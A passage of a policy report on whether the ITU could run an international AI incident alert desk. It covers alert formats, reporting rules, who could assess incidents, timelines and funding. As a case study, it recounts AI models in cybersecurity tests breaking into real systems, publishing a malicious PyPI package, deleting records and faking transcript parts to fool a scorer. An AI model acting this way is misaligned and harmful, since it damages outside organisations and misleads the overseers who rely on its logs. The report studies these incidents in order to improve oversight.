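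CAP defines severity by the threat to life or property, which causes trouble in a different kind of emergency. The theft of a model's weights might rate only "Moderate", a possible threat, on the first night, and a recipient who filtered out everything below "Severe" would miss the alert. The urgency scale also has a gap. "Expected" means within the next hour, so the target of reaching every affected country by the end of Saturday falls under "Future", which no sensible duty officer would choose for this message.

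### Keeping the details private

The ITU's slides show CAP alerts going from a government agency, through a service that collects them, to television, sirens, road signs, social media and online games. A developer would strongly object to a description of an unfixed flaw being distributed this widely.

CAP has two settings for narrower distribution. "Restricted" limits a message to people with a known operational need for it, and "Private" limits it to the addresses listed in the message. Both are only instructions to the recipient, so software that ignored them could still publish the text. A duty officer could also make the message public by choosing "Public" by mistake.

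The desk can reduce this risk by keeping its private channel separate from the public alert services and encrypting its messages. If it sends the removal steps and the sensitive details as separate messages, the incident field can link the two. A government that later decided to warn its public could issue its own "Public" message under the same incident name.

CAP already has a use outside public warnings. *Non-interactive Emergency Calls* (Schulzrinne, Tschofenig and Gellens, 2020) describes how a device can send CAP data directly to an emergency service, with no voice call. An AI developer's monitoring software could file a first report in a similar way. It would probably raise many false alarms, so a person should check each report before the desk forwards it.

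### An AI profile

Most of the remaining gaps can be closed without changing CAP itself, usually by writing a profile. A profile is a set of extra rules for using a general standard in one setting. OASIS's *CAPv1.2 IPAWS Profile v1.0* (2009) sets such rules for the US government's public alert system. Messages that follow a profile are still valid CAP, so ordinary CAP software can open them.

An AI profile could make the headline, instruction, contact and expiry time mandatory. It could standardize the names of the parameters for the component, version, developer and evidence of AI involvement, and require a Traffic Light Protocol label on every restricted message. Each message would need a signature, and each national team would need software to check it and reject forgeries. The profile should also require a modern fingerprint for attached files, because CAP's optional fingerprint uses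 SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

The ITU is a good place to write this profile. Its Study Group 17 worked on the adoption of CAP, according to Paul, and the same group is now drafting the ITU's security standards for AI agents. But a profile can't determine how certain the duty officer should be, or who decides whether to issue a warning.

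The ITU would also need to check its own teaching materials. Its 2025 slides list "Very Likely" as a certainty level and omit "Observed". Version 1.2 of the protocol includes "Observed" and keeps "Very Likely" only so that old messages still work. The slides leave out the category for chemical, biological and nuclear threats too. These are small errors in an introductory course, but they involve some of the fields an AI alert would depend on most.

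### Incident reports serve a different purpose

Governments already have forms for reporting AI incidents, and one of them might serve as the alert. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published the most general one. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 candidates in four existing sources. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

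The form is meant to help policymakers find patterns across many incidents. It has fields for the industry, the system's training data and the ethical principles at stake, but none for how soon others must act or what they should do. The AI system's name and version are optional, although a national team may need them. Another optional field asks for the steps to reproduce the incident, which would help researchers but would also help attackers on the first night of an emergency.

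The severity scale in the OECD's framework would improve an alert. It runs from "hazard" to "disaster", and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the scale suits stolen model weights better than CAP's does.

The EU has two sets of reporting rules. The first covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. The draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), resembles a report of a faulty product, with boxes for a serial number, a batch number and a post office box. Reports are due within two, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The EU has since postponed the main obligations for many of these systems to December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

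The second set covers the most powerful general-purpose models and is closer to an alert. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer that signs up must send the European Commission's AI Office an initial report with seven items, including the model involved, the chain of events and, usefully, any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer must also send a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

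| What a recipient may need | CAP | OECD framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon to act | Mandatory | No field | No field |
| How certain the event is | Mandatory | No field | No scale, but the developer must record what it doesn't yet know |
| What to do | Optional | No field | Mandatory if the developer recommends anything |
| Which AI system | No dedicated field | Optional | Mandatory |
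| Why it happened | No dedicated field | Link to AI mandatory, technical details optional | Chain of events first, root cause later |
| Corrections | Update or cancel at any time | No field | Update at least every four weeks |

The code's deadlines are too long for the test case. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that learned of the harmful code on Friday evening could wait until Wednesday to report it. If the harmful code seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline would be Sunday evening, a day after the hospitals needed the message. These deadlines are maximums, and the EU wants prompt reports. Freshfields lists early warning for authorities among the aims of the high-risk rules, which let a company send an incomplete report first.

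Developers may also disagree with regulators about which incidents must be reported. OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, named after a public repository of software components, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that another incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, was reportable but that future ones may not be.

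An alert desk should therefore accept a message before anyone has decided whether the law requires a report. The developer could send a short CAP message on Friday night and reuse much of its text in its EU report on Wednesday, because the code's items on the model, the harm and the recommended response correspond to CAP's parameter, description and instruction fields. For the CAP message, the developer would only have to add the scope, ratings for urgency, severity and certainty, and a telephone number that someone will answer at the weekend.

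## Could the ITU judge whether a frontier AI incident is serious?

Before a duty officer can rate an alert's severity and certainty, someone has to work out what the AI system did and what it might do next. The ITU has no team that could do this for a frontier model. Hiring such a team would solve only part of the problem, because most of the evidence is on the developer's servers.

### The Claude break-ins

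On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The account was provisional, and Anthropic promised to update it if the details changed. By September, when it published a much longer assessment, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and withdrawn its first explanation of the other three.

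All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. It told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a configuration error.

The worst incident closely resembles the test case. Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and eventually signed up with a disposable email address. Fifteen outside computers installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's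 live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it recognised the target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

### What the investigators needed

Anthropic needed its logs to find the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read, reasoned and did, but missed the fourth incident. Staff found that one in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

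The company also needed the models themselves. Its researchers picked points in the logs, edited what the model had just seen, and reran it from there to find out whether it would have acted differently. An outsider with only the logs could not have done this.

Outside investigators also need to talk to staff. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an article in The Decoder, adds the developer's training data to METR's list of requirements. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) has a similar list, which includes information about the tools an agent used. It also notes that current incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history.

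### Recklessness or concealment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this at face value. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The later experiments made the simulation explanation much less convincing. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

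In another experiment, the researchers added signs that the network was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns with these signs, up from about 11 per cent without them, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

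Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, but had not tried to hide its actions. That seems fair, though not all the evidence clearly supports it. The model admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal state gave only weak results.

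Whether an agent was reckless or concealed its actions matters to the people who receive an alert. A reckless agent's log is probably a reasonably complete list of the systems it touched, so responders can work through it. If the agent concealed its actions, the log may be incomplete, and systems missing from it may be infected.

Logs can also be false. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) evaluated agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that the agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7 per cent of them. The fakes were small and, according to the agents, meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but an investigator would still have to know to look for them.

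Software can't yet judge whether an incident is serious without human supervision. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

### What someone could know on the first night

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

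An alert has to go out sooner than that, but it doesn't require most of those findings. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would have the developer first check whether the model produced a new, working exploit, whether it evaded monitoring, and whether an outside user received information they could act on. The developer can answer fastest because it has the evidence, but according to the proposal, commercial and political pressure may make it a poor judge of its own incident.

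In the test case, responders would urgently need to know what the code does, where it is and how to remove it. A good malware analyst could work out much of that from a copy of the package, without seeing the model. National response teams do this work routinely, so the ITU's lack of expertise would matter least in a case like this. It would matter most if a developer reported that it had lost control of a model or that a model could help somebody design a pathogen, because there might be no file for an outsider to examine.

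The first report might also come from a victim. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face until at least a week after they began misbehaving. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If it had alerted the ITU at the same time, the ITU would have had to assess the intrusion with no developer to ask about it.

### The ITU's AI staff and standards

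ITU's March 2026 report to its Council identifies more than 40 staff "acting as active AI curators", a figure it cites as evidence of engagement in AI for Good programming. Organising a session on AI in farming takes knowledge of the field, but it is poor preparation for interpreting an AI agent's logs during an emergency.

The roughly 470 AI standards and related publications are also little evidence of the staff's expertise, since members' own specialists write most of the standards. The table sorts the work in the report by subject.

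| Subject | Examples | Use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Planning 5G, testing networks, predicting call quality, monitoring radio spectrum | Assessing damage to communications |
| Multimedia | Image coding, broadcasting, deepfake detection | Little, unless the emergency involves faked video |
| Health, food, cities and natural hazards | Guidance and research groups on applications of AI | Some contacts in the affected sectors |
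| Skills and policy | Courses, school clubs, advice on national AI strategies | Training officials who receive alerts |
| Security of AI agents | Standards on threats, trust and agents' identities | Tracing an agent to its operator |

Much of the ITU's AI work concerns multimedia, and the study group responsible for it has more than 150 AI-related recommendations. Its work on agents is newer and more relevant to judging incidents, but a standard for identifying agents helps only if an agent's developer has adopted it.

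The report lists no testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities and no investigation of an AI incident. The closest item is a framework for benchmarking generative AI in telecommunications, which could show how well a model runs a network. Another group has a new standard on methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning. The AI for Good Sandbox gives researchers computing power, data and models, so it has some of the equipment of a test laboratory, but it is meant to help people develop applications that follow ITU standards. An academic advisory group is writing a report whose subjects include artificial general intelligence.

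The ITU's members asked for AI that supports telecommunications, and the ITU has mostly provided that, so none of this is a failing on its part.

### How national institutes compare

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the public body best equipped to judge whether a frontier AI incident is serious. It has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Developers let it test leading models before release. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

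Much of the institute's advantage comes from its staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they include former employees of OpenAI and Google, and describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Such testing is costly to do well. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

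The American counterpart is much weaker. It belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its last director resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a bill to give the centre a legal basis and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June.

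Even the country with the most frontier developers has had trouble keeping a small evaluation team going. Money alone would not let the ITU match the British institute, which also depends on close relations with the companies whose models it tests.

### Hiring experts

The best argument for hiring staff is that they would answer to the ITU. The same people could work on both American and Chinese models, and they would still be there if a national institute lost its director or funding.

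A full evaluation team would be hard to justify, however. Covering a single desk around the clock takes about five full-time people, and most weeks they would have no emergency to assess. They could run tests in the meantime to keep their skills up, but those tests could cause the kind of incident the ITU was supposed to judge. In August 2026 the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

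Access is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", after Anthropic and METR had worked together on reviews for a year. The ITU would have to negotiate similar access with every major developer. Companies would reasonably ask who else could see their secrets in an organisation that answers to 194 governments. The ITU's legal authority is weakest when it comes to judging AI systems, so a developer that wanted to refuse would have a credible excuse.

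Two or three specialists would be much easier to justify. They couldn't reconstruct an incident, but they could ask a developer sensible questions and recognise an evasive answer. They would also know which outside expert to call.

### Borrowing experts

The people best able to judge an incident already work for national institutes, a few nonprofits and the developers. The ITU could ask the institutes for help case by case, or keep a roster of experts who had agreed to be on call. It would pay mainly for coordination and get experts who do this work every day. The ITU already has a small roster of staff volunteers for disasters, but their work, such as carrying satellite phones to Nicaragua, is quite different from judging AI incidents.

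The main weakness of relying on institutes would be their limited independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. China would have good reason to doubt that centre's opinion of a Chinese model, and the United States would probably distrust a Chinese institute just as much. The British institute's interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the intelligence agency, which is useful experience but won't reassure everybody. Many countries have no institute, so a panel of institutes would also look like a club of rich countries.

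A roster of individuals could avoid some of this. Each panel might have three members from different countries, none from the developer's home country or employed by a competitor. But few people have the skills. METR is already investigating the Claude incidents, and two of the three outside investigators at OpenAI came from METR. In a serious incident, many others, including the developer's own government, would want the same people at the same time.

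Confidentiality would limit what the panel could disclose. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the findings of Wijk and colleagues, though it removed little that mattered to their conclusions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns research speed rather than an incident, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

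That may be good enough for an alert, which contains little more than a conclusion and instructions. But a government told to shut down a hospital system would have to trust the panel's judgment without being able to check it. The ITU should therefore agree on terms with developers before an incident, including a promise that no company can delay or edit the panel's rating. Negotiating redactions during an incident would use up the time the alert was meant to save.

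### Passing on reports without judging them

The ITU's third option is to check who sent a report and forward it. This option is the fastest, needs the fewest staff and best fits the ITU's legal authority. It also keeps the ITU out of arguments about whose model is dangerous. Recipients with good technical teams might prefer it because they would see the original report rather than an ITU summary.

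An alert desk would risk sending false alarms. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some were serious, but others involved things like invented results, which other governments could do nothing about at short notice. If the desk forwarded every such report, its recipients would soon learn to ignore it. Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts suggest that automated reports would produce far more false alarms, although a scan built to miss nothing will always flag too much.

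An accurate report can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the ITU had learned about the PyPI package while it was online and sent every country a "Severe" alert. Fifteen computers had installed it, which would have looked like the start of an outbreak. Anthropic now believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. Hospitals might have disconnected their systems unnecessarily, and countries would have taken the next alert less seriously.

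Forwarding a developer's report without assessing it can also make an incident seem less serious than it is. If the ITU had forwarded Anthropic's July account, governments would have read that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Six weeks later, the company judged the same behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. The ITU would pass on a developer's excuses along with its facts, and countries without their own experts would be the least able to tell them apart.

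Labels would reduce both risks. The desk could mark a message "reported by the developer, not assessed" and put the developer's explanation in a separate field from the facts. It could also ask someone other than the developer for one quick confirmation. In the test case, the repository's operator could confirm within minutes that the component existed and when it went online, and a national team could examine a copy. If nobody replied within, say, an hour, the desk should send the message anyway and record that it was unconfirmed.

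This works for harmful code because recipients can check it themselves, but it works badly for a reported loss of control or dangerous capability, where they would have to rely on the developer's word and would have no component to delete. Those reports should go to the on-call panel first, and to a few governments able to act on them, before the desk considers telling everyone.

The ITU would therefore need outside experts for some emergencies but could relay others almost at once. It would need a few specialists on its own staff to tell which was which. For the PyPI package, someone who didn't understand Mythos 5's reasoning could still have written a first message giving the package's name, the hour it was online, and advice to delete it and change any exposed passwords.

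## How fast could the ITU act, and what could its staff do alone?

Writing a short warning takes minutes, but under present rules a warning written over a weekend would probably not go out until Monday. With a duty desk and authority agreed in advance, the ITU could send one in about two hours. Creating that desk and authority would take from a few months to several years, depending on who has to approve them.

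### The calendar for setting up a service

The priorities that governments agreed in Doha, as Gibson lists them, include no AI alert function, so an explicit and permanent mandate will probably have to wait until the next Plenipotentiary Conference, due in 2030. Under the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union* (1992), a quarter of the Member States, or the Council, can propose new dates for a conference. This helps if a venue becomes unsafe, but the Constitution still fixes a four-year cycle.

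The Council holds one ordinary session a year, so a government that missed the session in April and May 2026 had to wait until 2027. The deadline for members to write to the Secretary-General is eight weeks before the session, according to an ITU letter. Technical standards can move faster. Once a study group has settled the text, final approval of a purely technical standard takes about two months. Approval usually takes most of a year for a standard with policy implications, which might well include a message profile that defined severity levels for AI incidents.

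| Step | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Collect night-time contacts and test them | ITU staff | Weeks |
| Approve a format for AI alerts | A study group and the members | Two months to a year after the text is ready |
| Start a trial | The Council, if its existing powers allow it | The 2027 session, or about four weeks if it meets specially |
| Give the service a permanent mandate | The Plenipotentiary Conference | 2030 |
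| Amend the Constitution | The same conference, then each country | After 2030 |

### The special session of August 2026

The four-week estimate comes from a recent case. In spring 2026, conflict in the Middle East raised doubts about holding the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, and the Council agreed to review the matter later in the year. In a letter dated 31 July, the Council's chair, Nigerian communications minister Bosun Tijani, gave members 25 days' notice of a three-hour meeting in Geneva (Tijani, *Convening of an Extraordinary session of the Council*, 2026). The staff's report is dated 14 August (ITU, *Preparation for the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference*, 2026). The Council met on 25 August, and the circular on the result followed three days later (ITU, *Outcome of the Extraordinary session of the Council*, 2026).

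That is fairly quick for 48 governments, and they could probably be faster in a real crisis. More than 100 people followed the spring session online, so the Council would not need to allow three weeks for travel. But even a meeting within three days would be too late for the Friday-evening case.

The Council's decision is more useful here than how fast it met. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from Russia and neighbouring countries, had argued for keeping the conference in Doha. Its *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026) reports that most Council members spoke in favour of Doha. The Council also authorised the Secretary-General to cancel the Doha conference if it became unsafe or impossible to hold, taking into account advice from the UN's security department and "in close coordination with the Council". The fallback was a conference in Geneva in January 2027, at an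 extra cost of 1.51 million Swiss francs.

The conference went ahead in Doha, so the Secretary-General never had to use this authority. But governments had agreed in advance on the danger, the outside adviser and the action to take, and had left the final decision to one official. An AI alert rule would need all four. It would also require much more of governments, because moving a conference mainly affects its host, and the Secretary-General would have had days to consult.

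### Who would pay?

The ITU's budget for 2026-2027 is 327.2 million francs, slightly less than for the previous two years (ITU, *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027*, 2025). Member States contribute about 69 per cent of it. Each government chooses how many "contributory units" to pay, at 318,000 francs a unit per year.

The price of a unit is unlikely to rise soon. Before the Doha conference, the Council of the EU called for "zero nominal growth" in the unit, meaning it should stay the same in francs even as prices rise. According to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026), the ITU's own staff would propose no increase in Doha, and any change under a new method would apply only from 2032. The staff also had to save 6 million francs over the two years, and by May 2026 they had found half of it by cutting travel and short-term contracts.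 Councillors told them to look for cuts elsewhere if they wanted to start anything new.

An alert desk would cost little compared with the ITU's budget. The ITU pays about 100,000 francs a year for each of six posts for young professionals. Experienced officers who work nights might cost twice that, so the five people needed to staff one desk around the clock would cost roughly 1 million francs a year, or 0.6 per cent of the 2027 budget. A few AI specialists, secure software and regular drills would cost extra.

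Getting governments to pay every year would be harder, as a recent request for AI money showed. In March 2026 the secretariat used ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026) to request 1 million francs for "AI initiatives", and referred to an AI Fund set up the year before. Councillors asked exactly how the staff would spend the 1 million francs. In a separate debate on the ITU's finances, several called a dedicated AI fund premature and wanted AI for Good to rely on voluntary contributions. Others objected that donations were a poor basis for the ITU's ambitions and might be unfair to developing countries.

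By 7 May, the ITU had narrowed its request to AI for Good. The million francs would pay for 18 consultants and short-term staff, at about 56,000 francs each, for tasks such as recruiting sponsors, maintaining the networking platform and helping run competitions. The Council approved the request and, in its resolution, also asked the Secretary-General how the platform can be sustained. None of the listed tasks concerns incidents. The money was also left over from 2025, and a desk that has to open every night for years needs continuing funding.

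An alert desk would have to compete with treaty work that is already late. The ITU takes about 14 months to process some satellite filings that should take four. Its radiocommunication director told councillors that the staff had received filings for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025, and that another operator then announced plans to file for a million. The Council allocated 2.3 million francs of the savings to the problem. Each filing needs detailed technical study, so the backlog is weak evidence of how quickly the ITU could forward a warning. But a government waiting for its filing to be processed could reasonably ask why the ITU was hiring people for other work.

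### What the staff can do without a vote

The Convention lets the Secretary-General organise the staff's work, appoint people, publish information about telecommunications and write to governments. It also lets the Council give her other functions. She could probably pay for a few duty officers without asking the members for approval, because the current budget allows her to cover overspending on staff with savings elsewhere. She would have to find those savings while also cutting 6 million francs.

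ITU rules also let the Secretary-General, in exceptional circumstances, decide an urgent matter against the majority of the Coordination Committee if it cannot wait for the Council's next session. She chairs the committee, whose other members are her deputy and the three bureau directors. It meets at least monthly, and two members can request a meeting at any time. If she decides against the majority, she must promptly send the Council's members her reasons and any written objections from her colleagues. A disputed matter that is important but not urgent goes to the Council's next session.

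The committee deals with administration, finance, technical cooperation, external relations and public information, among other things. A warning to governments might count as external relations, but the rule only settles disagreements among five officials and can't enlarge the ITU's legal mandate.

The bureau directors mostly act on request. The radiocommunication director helps governments with interference complaints, the development director sends satellite phones, and the standardization director passes on reports of misused telephone numbers.

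Staff have sometimes gone further, apparently without a vote. They switched on the connectivity map on the day Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, and they asked Kaspersky Lab to investigate cyberattacks, which led the company to the Flame malware. Nobody seems to have objected to the map, perhaps because no government was behind the hurricane, but the Flame warning brought accusations of political bias.

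### Is anyone on duty at night?

The ITU does not seem to have a round-the-clock duty desk. The budget for the Secretary-General's departments covers conferences, publications, membership, staffing, finance and computing, but has no separate line for a duty desk.

The ITU's closest equivalent to a round-the-clock alert desk is probably its online database of ships' radio identities, which rescue services can search at any hour. But an alert desk also needs staff to take calls and ask developers which version of a component is infected. Some ITU staff would no doubt answer their own phones on a Saturday, but an AI developer is unlikely to have their numbers.

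### The Friday-evening case, hour by hour

Suppose that at 7 p.m. on Friday in California, when it is 4 a.m. on Saturday in Geneva, the developer in the test case confirms that its agent has uploaded the harmful code.

The table compares present rules with a delegated rule, under which governments authorise the Secretary-General in advance to send a warning when a report meets fixed criteria. There might be four criteria: the report comes from a verified contact; someone other than the sender has confirmed it, or an hour has passed without a reply; the code has reached several countries; and recipients can act immediately. The right-hand column also assumes a duty desk, a tested contact list and exchanged keys, without which the rule would be useless.

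| Time in Geneva | Present rules | Delegated rule and a duty desk |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 4 a.m. | The developer finds a switchboard number and a general email address. | A duty officer takes the call and rings back on a number the developer registered earlier. |
| 4.30 a.m. | The developer's email sits unread. | The officer has the component's name and the removal steps, and asks the repository's operator to confirm them. |
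| 5.15 a.m. | The operator deletes the component, but installed copies keep running. | The operator deletes the component and confirms the report. |
| 5.30 a.m. | Nobody at the ITU knows. | The officer calls the Secretary-General and tells the US government, which has half an hour to correct the facts. |
| 6.10 a.m. | Nobody at the ITU knows. | The alert goes to every national team. |
| 9 a.m. | An ITU official sees the news and calls colleagues. | The desk phones the teams that have not replied. |
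| Noon | The Secretary-General agrees to write to governments, and staff look for the right contacts. | The desk sends an update with new signs of infection. |
| 6 p.m. | An email reaches ministries that are closed for the weekend. | The desk tries regulators in countries where no team has answered. |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Most recipients open the email. | The Secretary-General sends the Council a report. |

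The left-hand column is fairly optimistic, because it assumes that an official notices the news and that the Secretary-General is willing to act. Even so, most governments read the message 53 hours after the developer's discovery. The law causes little of that delay, since the Secretary-General could probably have written to governments at 5 a.m. if somebody had woken her. By Monday, most well-connected teams would have heard through FIRST or a security company.

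With the delegated rule, the alert goes out after two hours and ten minutes, at 8.10 a.m. in Nairobi and 2.10 p.m. in Tokyo, so both teams have a good chance of meeting the Saturday deadline. Checking the report takes most of the two hours. The Secretary-General's part is short because she only has to confirm that the criteria are met. Her deputy could do this if she were on a plane.

Fixed criteria would still produce mistakes. If the fifteen computers that installed Claude Mythos 5's package from PyPI had been in several countries, the rule could have set off a worldwide false alarm. Reports that a developer has lost control of a model would still go to outside experts first, and they might not agree by 6 a.m., even with a timetable.

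### How health and nuclear agencies warn governments

The World Health Organization's Director-General has more freedom than this. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General consults the government of the country where an outbreak is happening. If the two disagree after 48 hours, a committee of outside experts gives its view, and the Director-General makes the final decision. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an international emergency although more of the experts opposed the declaration than supported it.

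A body with the power to declare an emergency may still be slow to use it. The WHO declared the West African Ebola outbreak an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported it. Anyone who can weigh the consequences of a warning can also delay it, which is a good argument for fixed criteria.

The regulations separately require the WHO to send countries, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a health risk. A first alert should copy this process rather than the declaration. It gets much less attention than a declared emergency, but it is closer to what hospitals would need on Saturday morning.

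The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works more like a relay. Under a 1986 convention, a country that has a nuclear accident with possible effects across borders must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA at once. The IAEA must then immediately inform other governments. Each country and the IAEA must keep a contact point available at all times, and the IAEA's emergency centre in Vienna has staff on call day and night. Governments adopted the convention five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it came into force a month later. After a catastrophe, governments can evidently move much faster than the ITU's calendar suggests.

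A relay has nothing to pass on if the responsible country keeps quiet. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. French scientists thought the ruthenium had probably come from the southern Urals, but Russia denied there had been an accident.

The nuclear model would be easier for the ITU to adopt because it resembles the relay of government notices under Article 35 of the ITU Constitution. The delegated rule goes further by letting a report from the developer start the process.

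### Why governments resist, and what might persuade them

Governments have good reasons to be wary of giving one official this power. Nobody can fully retract a global alert, and a country that reports a danger may suffer for it. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. A government could expect other countries to restrict its software companies in a similar way after an AI alert. Some governments might also want to exploit a newly discovered flaw before everyone fixes it.

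ITU members guard their control even over small matters. During the debate on fees in May 2026, one councillor warned against any mechanism that could raise the price of a unit without a decision by Member States. If members won't accept an automatic formula for fees, they will be much less willing to accept one for announcing that an American or Chinese AI agent is loose in foreign hospitals. The United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations in 2025, citing sovereignty.

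These governments also elect the Secretary-General. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won re-election in November with 164 of 173 votes, according to *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* (Pham, 2026). The ITU allows only one re-election to the same post, so she can't run for it again, but her successor will be able to seek a second term. Fixed criteria would protect a Secretary-General seeking re-election, who could tell an angry minister that the criteria had required the decision.

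The most useful safeguard is probably to limit what the message can contain. If the Secretary-General may only name the component, explain how to remove it and say who confirmed the report, governments have less to fear than if she can assign blame or rate a company's safety. The developer's government should get a short time to correct errors and could attach its own comment, but should not have a veto. Half an hour is long enough to catch a wrong version number, while a full day would bring back most of the delay the rule is meant to remove.

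Governments would also want a way to end this authority. The Council could let it expire after two years unless members voted to renew it. It could also require a written explanation within two days of each alert. The "close coordination" the Council asked for over Doha would have to happen after the warning, which would probably be the hardest concession to win.

The ITU's staff could make it easier by testing the rule for a year without sending any alerts. For every public AI incident, they would record whether it met the criteria, what alert they would have sent, and when. They would then show the Council how many of those alerts would have been false alarms. They could start without asking for permission, and the PyPI incident should be one of the first cases.

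## Why have Western governments distrusted the ITU since 2012?

Western governments have been wary of giving the ITU new powers since December 2012, when the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12) met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), the ITU's treaty on international telecommunication services. On the last day 89 countries signed the new version and 55 did not. The 55 included the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and every EU country that attended. The treaty itself was fairly mild, and their objections had more to do with what other members had tried to put into it and how the conference reached its decisions.

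### The treaty and the internet before Dubai

Governments agreed the previous version of the treaty in Melbourne in 1988, when state monopolies ran the telephones in most countries. It set principles for connecting international calls and dividing the revenue, and let operators make "special arrangements" outside the normal rules. According to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), some members still credit those arrangements with helping modern services spread worldwide. By 2012 private companies ran most networks and calls were moving to the internet, which the treaty didn't mention.

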